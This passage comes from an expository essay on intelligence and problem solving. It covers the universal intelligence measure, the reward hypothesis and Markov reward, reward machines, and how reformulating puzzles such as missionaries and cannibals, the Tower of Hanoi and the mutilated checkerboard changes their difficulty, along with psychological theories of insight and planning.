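Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1 in each environment so that they need no discount factor. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. Perfect performance in one 20-bit environment therefore adds slightly less to the score than getting a thousandth of the available reward in one 10-bit environment. This is why Deep Blue, which played only chess, gets a very low score, and a crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward gets a higher one.

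Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects this justification. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that it is hard to build a test from the definition, because no program can compute K exactly.

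The measure covers many goals, but the agent chooses none of them. The rewards in each environment are set in advance, so an agent could reach the maximum score without having to consider what is worth pursuing.

### Which goals can be rewards

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, went beyond defining goals and proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

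The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the truth of Sutton's hypothesis depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took a goal to be a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. They then proved that a reward can represent such preferences exactly when they meet five conditions:

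- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
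- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same experience t before two prospects multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and they guarantee a utility for every history. One could already call the change in utility at each step a reward. But calculating it may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes that need, because the utility of a history then breaks down in the same way as in Bellman's equation:

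u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Researchers call a reward of this kind, which depends only on the latest step, a Markov reward.

Preferences about dinner can easily violate the fifth condition. Suppose someone prefers Thai food to Italian, but prefers Italian if she had Thai the night before. Adding a Thai dinner the night before to both options then reverses her preference. Since γ(t) can't be negative, it can shrink the difference between two prospects but can't reverse it.

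Bowling and colleagues consider transitivity relatively uncontroversial, since a coherent goal could not involve circular preferences. Completeness is harder to defend. A judge may be unable to rank a more just outcome against a more merciful one, which is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent judge would prefer whichever outcome came with a small bonus, but a judge who cannot rank them might not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that reward can represent only goals that exclude incomparable and incommensurable values, and urges researchers to notice what they give up when they write a reward function. The economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962.

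The independence axiom also met with scepticism when von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed it. In 1953, Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom so that utilities could have several dimensions, some taking absolute priority over others.

Attitudes to risk can break the fifth condition. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1. An agent that only wants a high average always chooses 1, so its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of ¼. If it instead chooses the opposite of what chance gave it, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean prefers this second strategy. Its best action then depends on what it has already received, so no Markov reward on the original states can represent its preferences.

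Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments showed that people's choices often violate the rules of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have coherent goals but pursue them badly. This reply protects the hypothesis, but it makes it harder to say what evidence would show that her goals violated the conditions. It also assumes that her preferences exist before she starts choosing, which is doubtful if people have no fixed final ends.

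### A task that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer, Alice, who wants to use reward to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. Alice may specify the task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward conveys the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy scores worse.

One of their counterexamples needs only two states. A version of it might have a guard who works a morning shift, then an evening shift, then a morning shift again, whatever he does. On each shift he wears a red or a blue badge. Alice wants him to wear one colour in the mornings and the other in the evenings, and she doesn't mind which way round. There are four policies:

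| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes |
| blue | red | yes |
| red | red | no |
| blue | blue | no |

Suppose a Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Red must be at least as good as blue in the morning because red–blue is optimal, and blue must be at least as good as red because blue–red is optimal. So the two colours tie in the morning, and by the same argument they tie in the evening. The guard can therefore wear red on both shifts without losing any reward, which means that this unacceptable policy is also optimal.

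Letting one acceptable policy score higher than the other doesn't help. Write m for the rewards in the morning and e for those in the evening. If we leave out a factor that all four policies share, red–blue is worth m(red) + γe(blue) and blue–red is worth m(blue) + γe(red). Their sum equals that of red–red and blue–blue, because both sums contain the same four terms, so the two acceptable policies can't both beat the two unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues report that changing the discount factor or the way actions lead from state to state doesn't help either.

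*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that when several policies are optimal for a Markov reward, any policy that mixes their actions is also optimal. Such a reward therefore can't require a robot to keep going in the same direction while leaving the choice of direction open. It also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all their tests, a Markov reward could convey some of the sets but not others. The share it could convey fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also found an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does. But Alice has to know which environments Bob may face, because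 a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### Adding memory

Alice can express the guard's task with rewards if the state includes the colour he wore on his last shift. She gives him a reward of 1 for changing colour and 0 for keeping the same one. The best policy is then red–blue if he wears red on the first morning and blue–red if he wears blue. Wearing the same colour every time earns no reward. Adding the last colour to the state also restores the fifth condition. Before, having worn red in the morning reversed the preference between red and blue in the evening. Now the two preferences apply to different states, so they no longer conflict.

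Reward machines supply such memory systematically. A reward machine is a small device with a finite number of internal states. It runs alongside the environment, records the relevant parts of the past, and uses them to set the reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can express a policy ordering like the guard's, which a Markov reward cannot. For example, a reward machine can reward a miner for reaching the market only if he has first found his equipment and then some gold. As *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, the machine keeps just enough memory for ordinary learning methods to work again.

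The repair has limits. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that a finite machine can't keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a place. The designer could instead put the entire history into the state, but Abel and colleagues warn that histories are a poor basis for learning because the number of possible ones grows very quickly as they get longer. Somebody therefore has to choose what to remember. Alice can tell that the last colour matters, and that the weather on the last shift doesn't, only from knowing what she wants, since nothing about the shifts or the badges shows it.

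Programs can do some of this work. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from descriptions of tasks in ordinary language. The program works out what to remember, but someone still has to state the task. Defenders of the reward hypothesis can fairly say that adding memory lets rewards express a very wide range of goals. They then have to count the choice of states as part of specifying the goal, whereas the basic model treats states as a neutral description of the world.

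### Any behaviour maximises something

The guard's task is hard to express because two policies are acceptable and the others are not. When only one policy is acceptable, the task is easy to express. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that one can give a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for any other. This works for any fixed policy that gives one action for each state, including driving in circles or walking into a wall.

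Any behaviour maximises some utility over whole histories, since one can assign 1 to every history that fits the behaviour and 0 to the rest. In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this against coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent that avoids certain self-defeating choices must act as if it maximises expected utility. Even if that is true, Shah argued, it doesn't follow that the agent pursues goals in the ordinary sense, because every possible agent maximises some utility over histories. A utility fitted to behaviour afterwards explains it no better than a search problem written down after a sonnet is finished explains how the sonnet was written.

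Bowling and colleagues raise the related worry that if a goal is just a policy, achieving it means only carrying out the policy, which takes no intelligence. They therefore define goals as preferences between histories, without mentioning the environment. The agent then has to work out which behaviour will bring about the histories it prefers.

A good reply to the triviality objection is that *simple* utilities over *outcomes* do make predictions. Suppose an observer sees the driver take S–A–B–G every day and proposes that she wants to minimise the distance. If workmen close the road from A to B, this account predicts that she will switch to S–B–G, a distance of 6, rather than S–A–G, a distance of 7. Suppose the observer instead proposes a reward of +1 for each road on her usual route and −1 for any other. S–A–G and S–B–G each contain one road from her usual route and one other, so both earn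 0, and this account does not predict which she will take. Both accounts fit her past behaviour perfectly, but her choice after the closure could refute only the first.

The reply works only if the observer limits what counts as an outcome before looking at the behaviour. Otherwise, if the driver takes S–A–G, the observer can always add that she values the coast road, and then add something else the next time. She may love the view or may not know that B has a road to G, and her choice alone doesn't show which. To explain her behaviour by a utility, the observer needs independent evidence about what she believes, and must fix the utility in advance and test it on enough new choices.

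### Staying able to solve other problems

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke adds to Newell and Simon's account the condition that a solution must obey path constraints. The solver has to remain a general problem solver, so it shouldn't solve one problem in a way that damages its ability to solve others. For example, the driver might save one unit on the way to G by not stopping for oil. On path cost alone, this is the best way to get to G, even though the driver arrives with a ruined engine.

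Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't capture this constraint either, even though they designed it to measure general intelligence. It scores the agent separately in each environment, as if the agent started afresh every time. Damage in one environment can reduce later rewards there, but it doesn't affect the agent's score in the others.

One way to include the constraint in a path value is to assign a value to lost capacity. The state must then include the engine's condition, and the value of arriving in G must include what the car will be worth afterwards. An agent that maximises reward over its whole life doesn't need a separate rule to protect its abilities, because losing them lowers its later rewards. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the driver will need the car for a trip worth 50, the working engine is worth 5, and she should stop for oil. But if the chance is only 1 in 100, the engine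 is worth 0.5, and by the same calculation she should drive on and ruin it.

Someone who thinks that a solver must never sacrifice its general capacity will want more than a finite penalty for doing so. If both actions and results are certain, removing the damaging moves from the problem is enough. If every action carries some risk, a finite penalty always leaves some risk of damage that is worth accepting for a given saving. With a penalty of 1,000, the driver will still accept a risk of just under 1 in 1,000 to save one unit. To rule this out, she would have to make the risk of damage as low as possible before considering anything else. That violates continuity, since no increase in that risk, however small, would be worth accepting to save any amount of time. Hausner's utilities with several dimensions can represent such a priority, but a single number can't.

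A weaker rule would be that the solver's capacity must not fall *on average*. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this type can violate both independence and continuity. Three options illustrate the problem with independence:

| Option | Progress on the task | Change in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| careful work | 1 | 0 |
| reckless work | 4 | −2 |
| training | 0 | +2 |

The rule forbids reckless work, so the solver prefers careful work. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the solver works or trains. If the work would be careful, the average progress is 0.5. If the work would be reckless, the average progress is 2 and the average change in capacity is 0, which the rule allows. The solver now prefers reckless work, even though the chance of training is the same in both cases.

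Once the coin has come up for work, such a solver will not get the training that was supposed to make up for the damage, but its plan still requires it to work recklessly. Bowling and colleagues suggest that sensible goals must also meet another condition, that the best action after a given history shouldn't depend on pasts that might have happened but didn't. If that is right, the average rule is a poor way to express Vervaeke's constraint, because what protects a solver is the capacity it actually has left.

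A penalty for lost capacity therefore seems the most promising way to include the constraint in a single path value. People accept small losses of this kind, such as a night's sleep before a deadline. But to set the penalty, the solver needs to know which problems it may face later, how likely they are and how much each matters. Legg and Hutter's weights cover every computable environment, but nobody can calculate them exactly, and they have little to do with the trips this driver is likely to make. She has to pick out the few possible future problems worth considering, an ability that Vervaeke calls relevance realization.

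## How the representation of a problem changes its difficulty

The puzzle of ferrying three missionaries and three cannibals across a river can be laborious or almost trivial, depending on what the solver treats as a state and what as a move. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), Saul Amarel reformulated the puzzle five times, making it easier to solve each time without changing the people, the boat or the rules.

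### One river crossing in several descriptions

The table lists the number of states in four of these descriptions, for six people and a boat that holds two. The first three figures include positions in which someone is eaten.

| What a state records | Number of states |
|---|---|
| whether each person is on the left bank, on the right bank or in the boat, and where the boat is | 992 |
| which bank each person and the boat are on | 128 |
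| how many missionaries and cannibals are on the left bank, and where the boat is | 32 |
| only the positions that link one stage of the crossing to the next | at most 7 |

In the most detailed description, people get into and out of the boat one at a time, so ferrying two of them takes five moves: two to load, one to cross and two to unload. In Amarel's version of the puzzle, cannibals must not outnumber missionaries in the boat either, so a program has to check the boat as well as the banks.

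Amarel proved that the program doesn't need to check whether the missionaries in the boat are safe. If there are missionaries on both banks, neither bank can have more cannibals than missionaries. Since the totals are equal, each bank must have equal numbers of both. The only other safe arrangements have all the missionaries on one bank. A boat that takes people from one safe arrangement to another can carry cannibals alone, equal numbers of both, or more missionaries than cannibals, all of which are safe. The program can therefore treat loading, crossing and unloading as one move. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, make 2⁷ = 128 states, the figure the AI pioneer John McCarthy gives in *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978).

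The rules of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle don't depend on which missionary or cannibal is where. A program that tracks three cannibals individually has three ways to choose which two cross first, and it will explore what follows from each. If it tracks only how many missionaries and cannibals are on each bank, the three choices are the same move. This representation has 2(N + 1)² states for N missionaries and N cannibals, which is 32 for three of each.

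Amarel then noticed that swapping the banks and reversing the order of the crossings turns any valid solution into another valid solution. A program that has found the positions it can reach in five crossings has therefore also found the positions from which it could finish in five. The whole solution takes eleven crossings, so the program only has to find the sixth, in which a missionary and a cannibal return together, to join the two halves.

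A picture makes this step much easier to find. Amarel drew the positions on a grid, with a row for each number of missionaries on the left bank and a column for each number of cannibals there:

| Missionaries | 0 cannibals | 1 cannibal | 2 cannibals | 3 cannibals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | start |
| 2 | – | – | safe | – |
| 1 | – | safe | – | – |
| 0 | goal | safe | safe | safe |

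The safe positions form a Z on the grid. Each trip to the right bank moves one or two steps left or down, or one step in each direction, and each return trip moves up, right or both. The first four crossings stay on the top bar. The fifth takes two missionaries over and reaches the diagonal, leaving one missionary and one cannibal on the left bank. Someone must then bring the boat back, and the only safe moves are to the previous square or to the diagonal square with two of each on the left bank. From there, the two missionaries on the left bank can cross to reach the bottom bar. The grid makes it easy to see that moving back to two of each is the only way to make progress.

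Amarel reports from experience, citing no experiment, that people solved the puzzle much more easily on the grid. The grid also shows why four missionaries and four cannibals can't cross in a boat for two. Two missionaries go over and one has to come back, which leaves three missionaries on the left bank and only two places in the boat.

In the last reformulation, each slide along a bar and each jump between bars counts as a single move. The solver first plans from one critical position to the next, then fills in the crossings. This helps most with larger versions of the problem. In one of Amarel's examples, nine missionaries and one cannibal on the left bank have to change places with eight cannibals on the right, using a boat that holds four. Counting the people on each bank gives 200 states, but the larger moves connect at most nine. A short search finds three plans, of 15, 21 and 27 crossings.

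McCarthy remarks that with only 32 states "any search will do", so a computer doesn't need the grid. But people find the puzzle hard. Amarel attributes this to the deceptive sixth crossing and to limited memory, which people soon exhaust if they try sequences systematically.

### The same states, sixteen times the work

Psychologists have also changed the description of a puzzle while keeping the number of states the same. The Tower of Hanoi with three discs has 27 arrangements. John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote it as stories about three monsters with three globes, in which every arrangement and every permitted move has a counterpart in the original. The monsters pass globes to one another in the Monster Move puzzle, while in the Monster Change puzzle each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size.

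| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| disc | globe | monster |
| peg | monster | size of globe |
| Only the top disc on a peg may move. | If a monster holds two globes, it may pass on only the larger. | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe. |
| A disc may not go on top of a smaller disc. | A globe may not go to a monster that holds a larger one. | A globe may not change to the size of a larger monster's globe. |

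The order of sizes is reversed, so the largest globe or monster plays the part of the smallest disc.

According to *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991), people took about twice as long to solve the Change puzzles as the Move puzzles. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions in 1985. The hardest took people 29.39 minutes on average, and the easiest, the original with pegs and discs, took 1.83. The characters in the story don't cause the difference. When other researchers replaced the missionaries and cannibals with elves and men, the change had no measurable effect on how long people took or which moves they made.

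Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon traced the difference to what a person must keep in mind to check whether a move is legal. In the Move puzzle, people quickly compared two globes held by one monster, but took longer when different monsters held them, because they had to remember one globe while looking at the other. In the Change puzzle, they had to imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with a real one. With pegs and discs, by contrast, a player can see which disc is on top and can't pull one out from underneath.

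A difference of a few seconds a move cannot explain a difference of 27 minutes. The gap arises because people who struggle to check one move can't plan two. Their attempts had two phases. In the first, they moved slowly, often broke the rules, and ended as far from the goal as they began. Then, usually within the last minute or so, they went almost straight to the solution. This second phase went at about the same speed in every version, and the harder versions took longer because the first phase lasted longer. The pauses between the final moves suggest that people were planning in pairs, with one move to clear the way and one to make progress.

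Kotovsky and Kushmerick turned this account into a computer model with a working memory of about five items. At first, the rule about where a globe may go takes up four places in the Move puzzle and five in the Change puzzle. When five places are filled, each item has an even chance of dropping out, so the rule alone is enough to make the model forget items in the Change puzzle. Each time the model breaks a rule, it has some chance of learning to store that rule as a single item, which frees room for planning. The psychologist John Anderson had proposed a different explanation in 1990, that people choose between planning and simply moving nearer the goal according to how much effort each takes. Kotovsky and Kushmerick think instead that planning is nearly impossible for people at first.

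Better equipment can reduce the mental load of solving a problem. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the Change puzzle directly solved it in half the time it took others with paper and pencil. Practice on one version of a puzzle does little at first to help people solve another. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people trained on a Move puzzle before attempting Change puzzles. The training did not help until the third attempt.

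These puzzles have the same states, the same moves and the same shortest path, so the formal model alone predicts that they are equally difficult. Defenders of the model can reply that people search a finer-grained space, in which imagining a globe and comparing it with another are separate moves. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon took this view, and their model fitted the main pattern of their results. On this view, researchers have to find out which mental steps a person needs for one move, because the rules of the puzzle alone don't determine that person's problem space.

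### Tiling a board with two squares missing

Newell and Simon illustrated a better problem space with a checkerboard missing two diagonally opposite corners. The task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 tiles, each covering two neighbouring squares, or to prove that this is impossible.

The obvious approach is to try laying tiles, which quickly gives an answer on a four-by-four board. If the columns are labelled a to d and the rows 1 to 4 from the top, and a1 and d4 are removed, then b1 must share a tile with c1 or b2.

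- If b1 goes with c1, every later tile has only one possible place. Square d1 must go with d2, d3 with c3, c2 with b2, a2 with a3 and b3 with b4. This leaves a4 and c4, which don't touch.
- If b1 goes with b2, then a2 must go with a3, a4 with b4 and c4 with c3. Square b3 now has no free neighbour.

Both options fail after a total of ten placements, so the small board can't be covered. The same method works in principle on the full board, but it takes a computer more than 750,000 placements.

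The other approach is to count colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so if both missing squares are white, 32 black and 30 white squares remain. Every tile covers one of each. After 30 tiles, two black squares are left, and no tile can cover both. In terms of the search model, a state is now just a pair of numbers, and the only move subtracts one from each:

(32, 30) → (31, 29) → … → (2, 0).

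There are 31 states in a line and no choices to make. The goal, (0, 0), is not among them.

This description leaves out the tiles' positions, so we can use it to prove that some boards are impossible to cover, but not to find out how to cover the others. Suppose we restore the two missing corners, then remove both neighbours of one corner and any two other squares of that corner's colour. The board now has 30 squares of each colour, but no tile fits on the isolated corner. With Amarel's head counts, by contrast, any plan that works for the counts also works for the people.

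Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990) is a study of how people find the colour argument. One graduate student worked on the puzzle for 18 hours without solving it. Kaplan and Simon prepared four versions of the board: one blank, one with coloured squares, one with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter" instead. All four permit the same placements, so a program that lays tiles would do equally well on each.

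People did best when the squares were labelled "bread" and "butter" and worst when the board was blank. Solvers can easily take a checkerboard's familiar colours for decoration, but the words have no ordinary reason to be there, and people wondered what they were for. Hints also helped, as did a habit Kaplan and Simon called noticing invariants, which means looking for what stays the same from one failed attempt to the next. However people arranged the tiles, the two squares left over had the same colour or the same word. Noticing this gave solvers a reason to think about what each tile covers instead of where to put the next one.

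The failed attempts were useful because they produced the pattern that led people to stop trying to lay tiles. Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a representation as well as within one. The experiment supports their account of what makes a helpful feature easier to notice. It provides less evidence about where such features come from, because the experimenters had already marked the squares in the right way on three of the boards.

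Once somebody thinks of counting colours, the proof takes a few seconds. The search model describes the proof well, and it also describes the tile-laying that came before. The student's 18 hours were hard because no sequence of moves in laying tiles leads to counting colours.

### Two theories of getting stuck

People who find the colour argument often feel that it came to them all at once. Psychologists call this insight, and they studied it long before anyone wrote a computer program. Öllinger and Goel describe how Wolfgang Köhler observed chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1914 and 1917. One of them, Sultan, couldn't reach a banana with either of two sticks. After a few minutes he joined the sticks together and pulled the banana in. Later accounts divide the process into exploring, getting stuck, having the insight and carrying it out. There are two rival theories of how people get stuck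 and how they get out again.

In Ohlsson's theory of representational change, past experience leads people to represent a problem in a way that excludes the solution. They can change the representation by dropping a constraint that the problem never imposed, or by breaking a familiar pattern into its parts. In 1999 Günther Knoblich, Ohlsson and two colleagues tested this with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, each of which had to be made true by moving one stick.

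| False equation | Solution | What has to change | Sticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | the numbers | 12 |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | the plus sign | 9 |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | the idea that an equation has one equals sign | 13 |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | the X, which has to come apart to make a V | 13 |

In ordinary arithmetic, the numbers vary from one sum to the next, but people can't change a plus into a minus, and statements like 3 = 3 = 3 are rare. The theory therefore predicts that the first equation is the easiest of the first three and the third is the hardest. It also predicts that the X causes difficulty, because one stick of an X means nothing by itself, whereas the last stick of VII is already a numeral.

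The results followed these predictions. Once people had solved a problem of a difficult type, they found others of that type easier, as expected if they had permanently dropped a constraint. The second equation was harder than the first even though it has fewer sticks to try, so the number of possible moves doesn't explain the pattern.

Many people stayed stuck for minutes, which is hard to explain as a search that simply tries the numbers first and the signs later. With about a dozen sticks on the table, such a search should reach the signs soon. Knoblich, Ohlsson and Gary Raney recorded eye movements in 2001 and found that people looked mainly at the numbers at first, and that those who went on to succeed gave more attention to the signs later on.

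James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed the rival theory, progress monitoring, in 2001. They applied it to the nine-dot problem, in which people must join nine dots with four lines without lifting the pen. The usual explanation for its difficulty is that people assume the lines must stay inside the square formed by the dots. MacGregor and colleagues attributed it to how people judge their progress. At each step, people draw the line that crosses off the most new dots. They look for a different approach only when they see that they are falling behind the rate they need, which is the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left.

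The table compares a typical failed attempt, in which the pen goes round the edge of the square, with the solution. In the solution, the pen moves along the top row and past its right end, comes back diagonally through two dots to a point below the left column, goes up that column, and finishes diagonally from the top left dot to the bottom right.

| Line | New dots needed | New dots, round the edge | New dots, solution |
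|---|---|---|---|
| first | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| second | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| third | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| fourth | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 |

The failed attempt does exactly as well as the solution for the first three lines. A person who plans only one line ahead therefore sees no problem until the last line, and has no reason to leave the square before then.

This leads to the prediction that more people will solve the problem if they are given a diagonal inside the square as their first line than if they are given a line along the top row that runs on beyond the square. After the diagonal, somebody who stays inside the square can cross off only three more dots with the next two lines, compared with four after the top row, and should therefore notice sooner that they are falling behind. If the main obstacle is the assumption that lines must stay inside the square, however, the top-row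 line should help more, because it shows that lines may go outside. MacGregor and colleagues found that 53% of the people given the diagonal solved the problem, compared with 31% of those given the line that went outside.

This result fits a 1981 experiment in which Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people outright that they had to draw outside the square, and most still failed. Trina Kershaw and Ohlsson replied in 2004 that the problem has several sources of difficulty, so removing one shouldn't be expected to make it easy. For example, people also have to turn at points where there is no dot, which they rarely do in join-the-dots puzzles. The reply is plausible, but a theory is hard to refute if its supporters can add another constraint whenever a hint fails, instead of naming the constraints before they see the results.

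In 2003, Gary Jones tested the representational change and progress monitoring theories against each other, using a game in which the player moves parked cars to let a taxi out of a car park. In the difficult versions, the player has to move the taxi itself before the exit is clear, and people tend not to think of this. His results gave some support to both theories, but representational change predicted performance better. The game doesn't limit the number of moves, so players can't calculate the rate of progress they need, as they can in the nine-dot problem, which allows only four lines. This may have put progress monitoring at a disadvantage.

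Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of puzzles. In *What makes an insight problem?* (2004), Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod refer to a classification that separates "pure" insight problems from hybrids and counts the nine-dot problem as a hybrid. A theory that explains it well may not apply to puzzles that people can solve only by seeing them differently. To address this, they studied coin-rearranging puzzles and found that people chose their moves by the same rule of visible progress. They suggested that some of the feeling of insight arises after the solution, when people recode what they have done in simpler terms.

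Ormerod and Ross also consider it a fallacy to infer that a special mental process produced a solution because the solution felt sudden. They recommend studying the feeling and the process separately. A solution can feel sudden even if an ordinary search led up to it. This removes one popular argument for representational change, but it doesn't affect the matchstick results, which concern how often people succeeded, not how it felt.

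The theories also explain partly different things. Progress monitoring explains when people give up on an approach, but it explains less about what they try instead, which the matchstick experiments examine. Somebody who realises on the third line that the nine-dot problem is going badly still has to think of drawing outside the square.

Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich combined the two approaches in *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* (2014). Sixteen matches form five equal squares, some of which share sides, and the task is to move three matches to leave four squares of the same size. The four squares must use all sixteen matches, so no two can share a side. The experimenters gave some of the 168 participants a hint that narrowed the search, some a hint about how to see the problem, and some both. Each hint had little effect by itself, but together they raised the proportion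 who succeeded.

Their explanation is that the original space is so large that people can keep trying moves without noticing that they are stuck, so they never look for another way to see the problem. Even people who do see it differently have to search again, because there are still many ways to move three matches.

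## Choosing a representation and deciding what is relevant

Kaplan and Simon's idea that people search for a representation, as well as within one, goes back to a defence of the search model in Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture. Newell and Simon suggested that counting colours on the mutilated checkerboard, which seems to avoid search, may only move it "from a space of possible problem solutions to a space of possible representations". They did not describe how such a search would work. They called the discovery and evaluation of representations largely unexplored, and expected researchers to spend much of the next decade looking for its laws.

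The suggestion explains little until someone specifies the states of this second space, how a solver moves between them, and what makes one representation better than another.

### The value of a simplified picture

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, specify much of this for one kind of representation. They start from a full description of a task, made up of separate causes and effects, such as the fact that a sofa stops anyone who walks into it. A simplified picture, which they call a construal, keeps some of these facts and leaves out the rest. A person plans as if the omitted facts did not exist, but then has to carry out the plan in the real world. The value of a picture c is

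VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

VOR stands for "value of representation". π_c is the best plan according to the picture, and U(π_c) is the expected result of following it in the real task. C(c) is the effort of holding the picture in mind, which Ho and colleagues take to be the number of items in it.

Suppose someone has to cross a crowded room by one of three routes, which take 6, 8 and 10 steps. A sofa blocks the shortest route, a table blocks the middle one, and a lamp stands in a corner, out of the way. The penalty is 1 for each step and 100 for getting stuck.

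| Objects in the picture | Planned route | Result in the real room | Cost of the picture | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 steps | stuck, −100 | 0 | −100 |
| sofa | 8 steps | stuck, −100 | 1 | −101 |
| sofa and table | 10 steps | −10 | 2 | −12 |
| sofa, table and lamp | 10 steps | −10 | 3 | −13 |

The other four combinations also leave the walker stuck. The best picture therefore contains the sofa and the table but not the lamp. The table belongs in the picture even though the walker never goes near it, because the middle route would look open without it.

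Ho and colleagues tested the formula with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven obstacles, whose positions changed from maze to maze. People moved a dot to a goal and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model gives better pictures a higher probability, without assuming that everybody finds the best one. It predicts awareness of an obstacle by adding up the probabilities of the pictures that contain it. In the first experiment, with 161 people and twelve mazes, the obstacles with high predicted probabilities were mostly the ones people reported noticing.

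A harder test used obstacles that affect the choice of route but lie far from the best route, like the table in the crowded room. The obstacles disappeared as soon as the dot moved, so people had to plan beforehand. They then chose which of two places an obstacle had occupied. The formula predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

People might remember some obstacles better only because of how the maze looks or where the dot went. To test this, the experimenters showed other people the same patterns for equally long but gave them an unrelated task. Another group collected crumbs along a path that an earlier participant had taken, so they made the same moves without planning them. Even after accounting for what these two groups remembered, the formula helped explain what the planners remembered. In another version, people had to uncover each obstacle by moving the mouse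 over it. They tended to uncover the obstacles that scored higher under the formula and to look at them for longer.

Someone who keeps the whole maze in mind and searches it would also notice some obstacles more than others, as a by-product of the search. Ho and colleagues therefore compared their formula with ten other predictors, including two based on heuristic search programs, one of them related to A*. The formula improved the predictions on every measure, but it wasn't always the most important predictor. In the first experiment, an obstacle's closeness to the person's own path mattered most. For obstacles far from the best route, the formula did better than any of the other predictors.

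These results are good evidence that people simplify a problem in ways that suit the plan, but they don't show that people search among possible simplifications. To get the predictions, Ho and colleagues had a computer work out the best plan for every possible picture. With n obstacles there are 2ⁿ pictures, which is 128 for seven obstacles and more than a billion for thirty. Ho and colleagues say that this procedure is not a model of how people think, and they leave open how people find good pictures.

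### Building the picture during the search

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out a paradox in choosing a picture by its exact value. To learn that the picture with the sofa and the table has a value of −12, the walker has to work out what a plan based on that picture would lead to in the real room, which also contains the lamp. But to do that, the walker must already have the full picture in mind and could have planned with it instead.

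They propose that people build the picture while they plan. In a maze, their model works as follows:

1. Start with only the moving dot, the goal and the wall in the middle, and plan a route.
2. Imagine following the route one step at a time.
3. Before each step, look at the real maze to see whether anything is in the way.
4. If something is, add it to the picture and plan a new route from there.
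5. Forget objects with a probability that depends on how long ago they entered the picture.

In the crowded room, the walker plans the shortest route and notices the sofa, tries the middle route and notices the table, then takes the long route. The walker never compares sets of objects or thinks about the lamp. The planner in the model is partly random, so it sometimes picks the long route first and leaves the sofa and the table out of its representation, although Ho's formula includes both.

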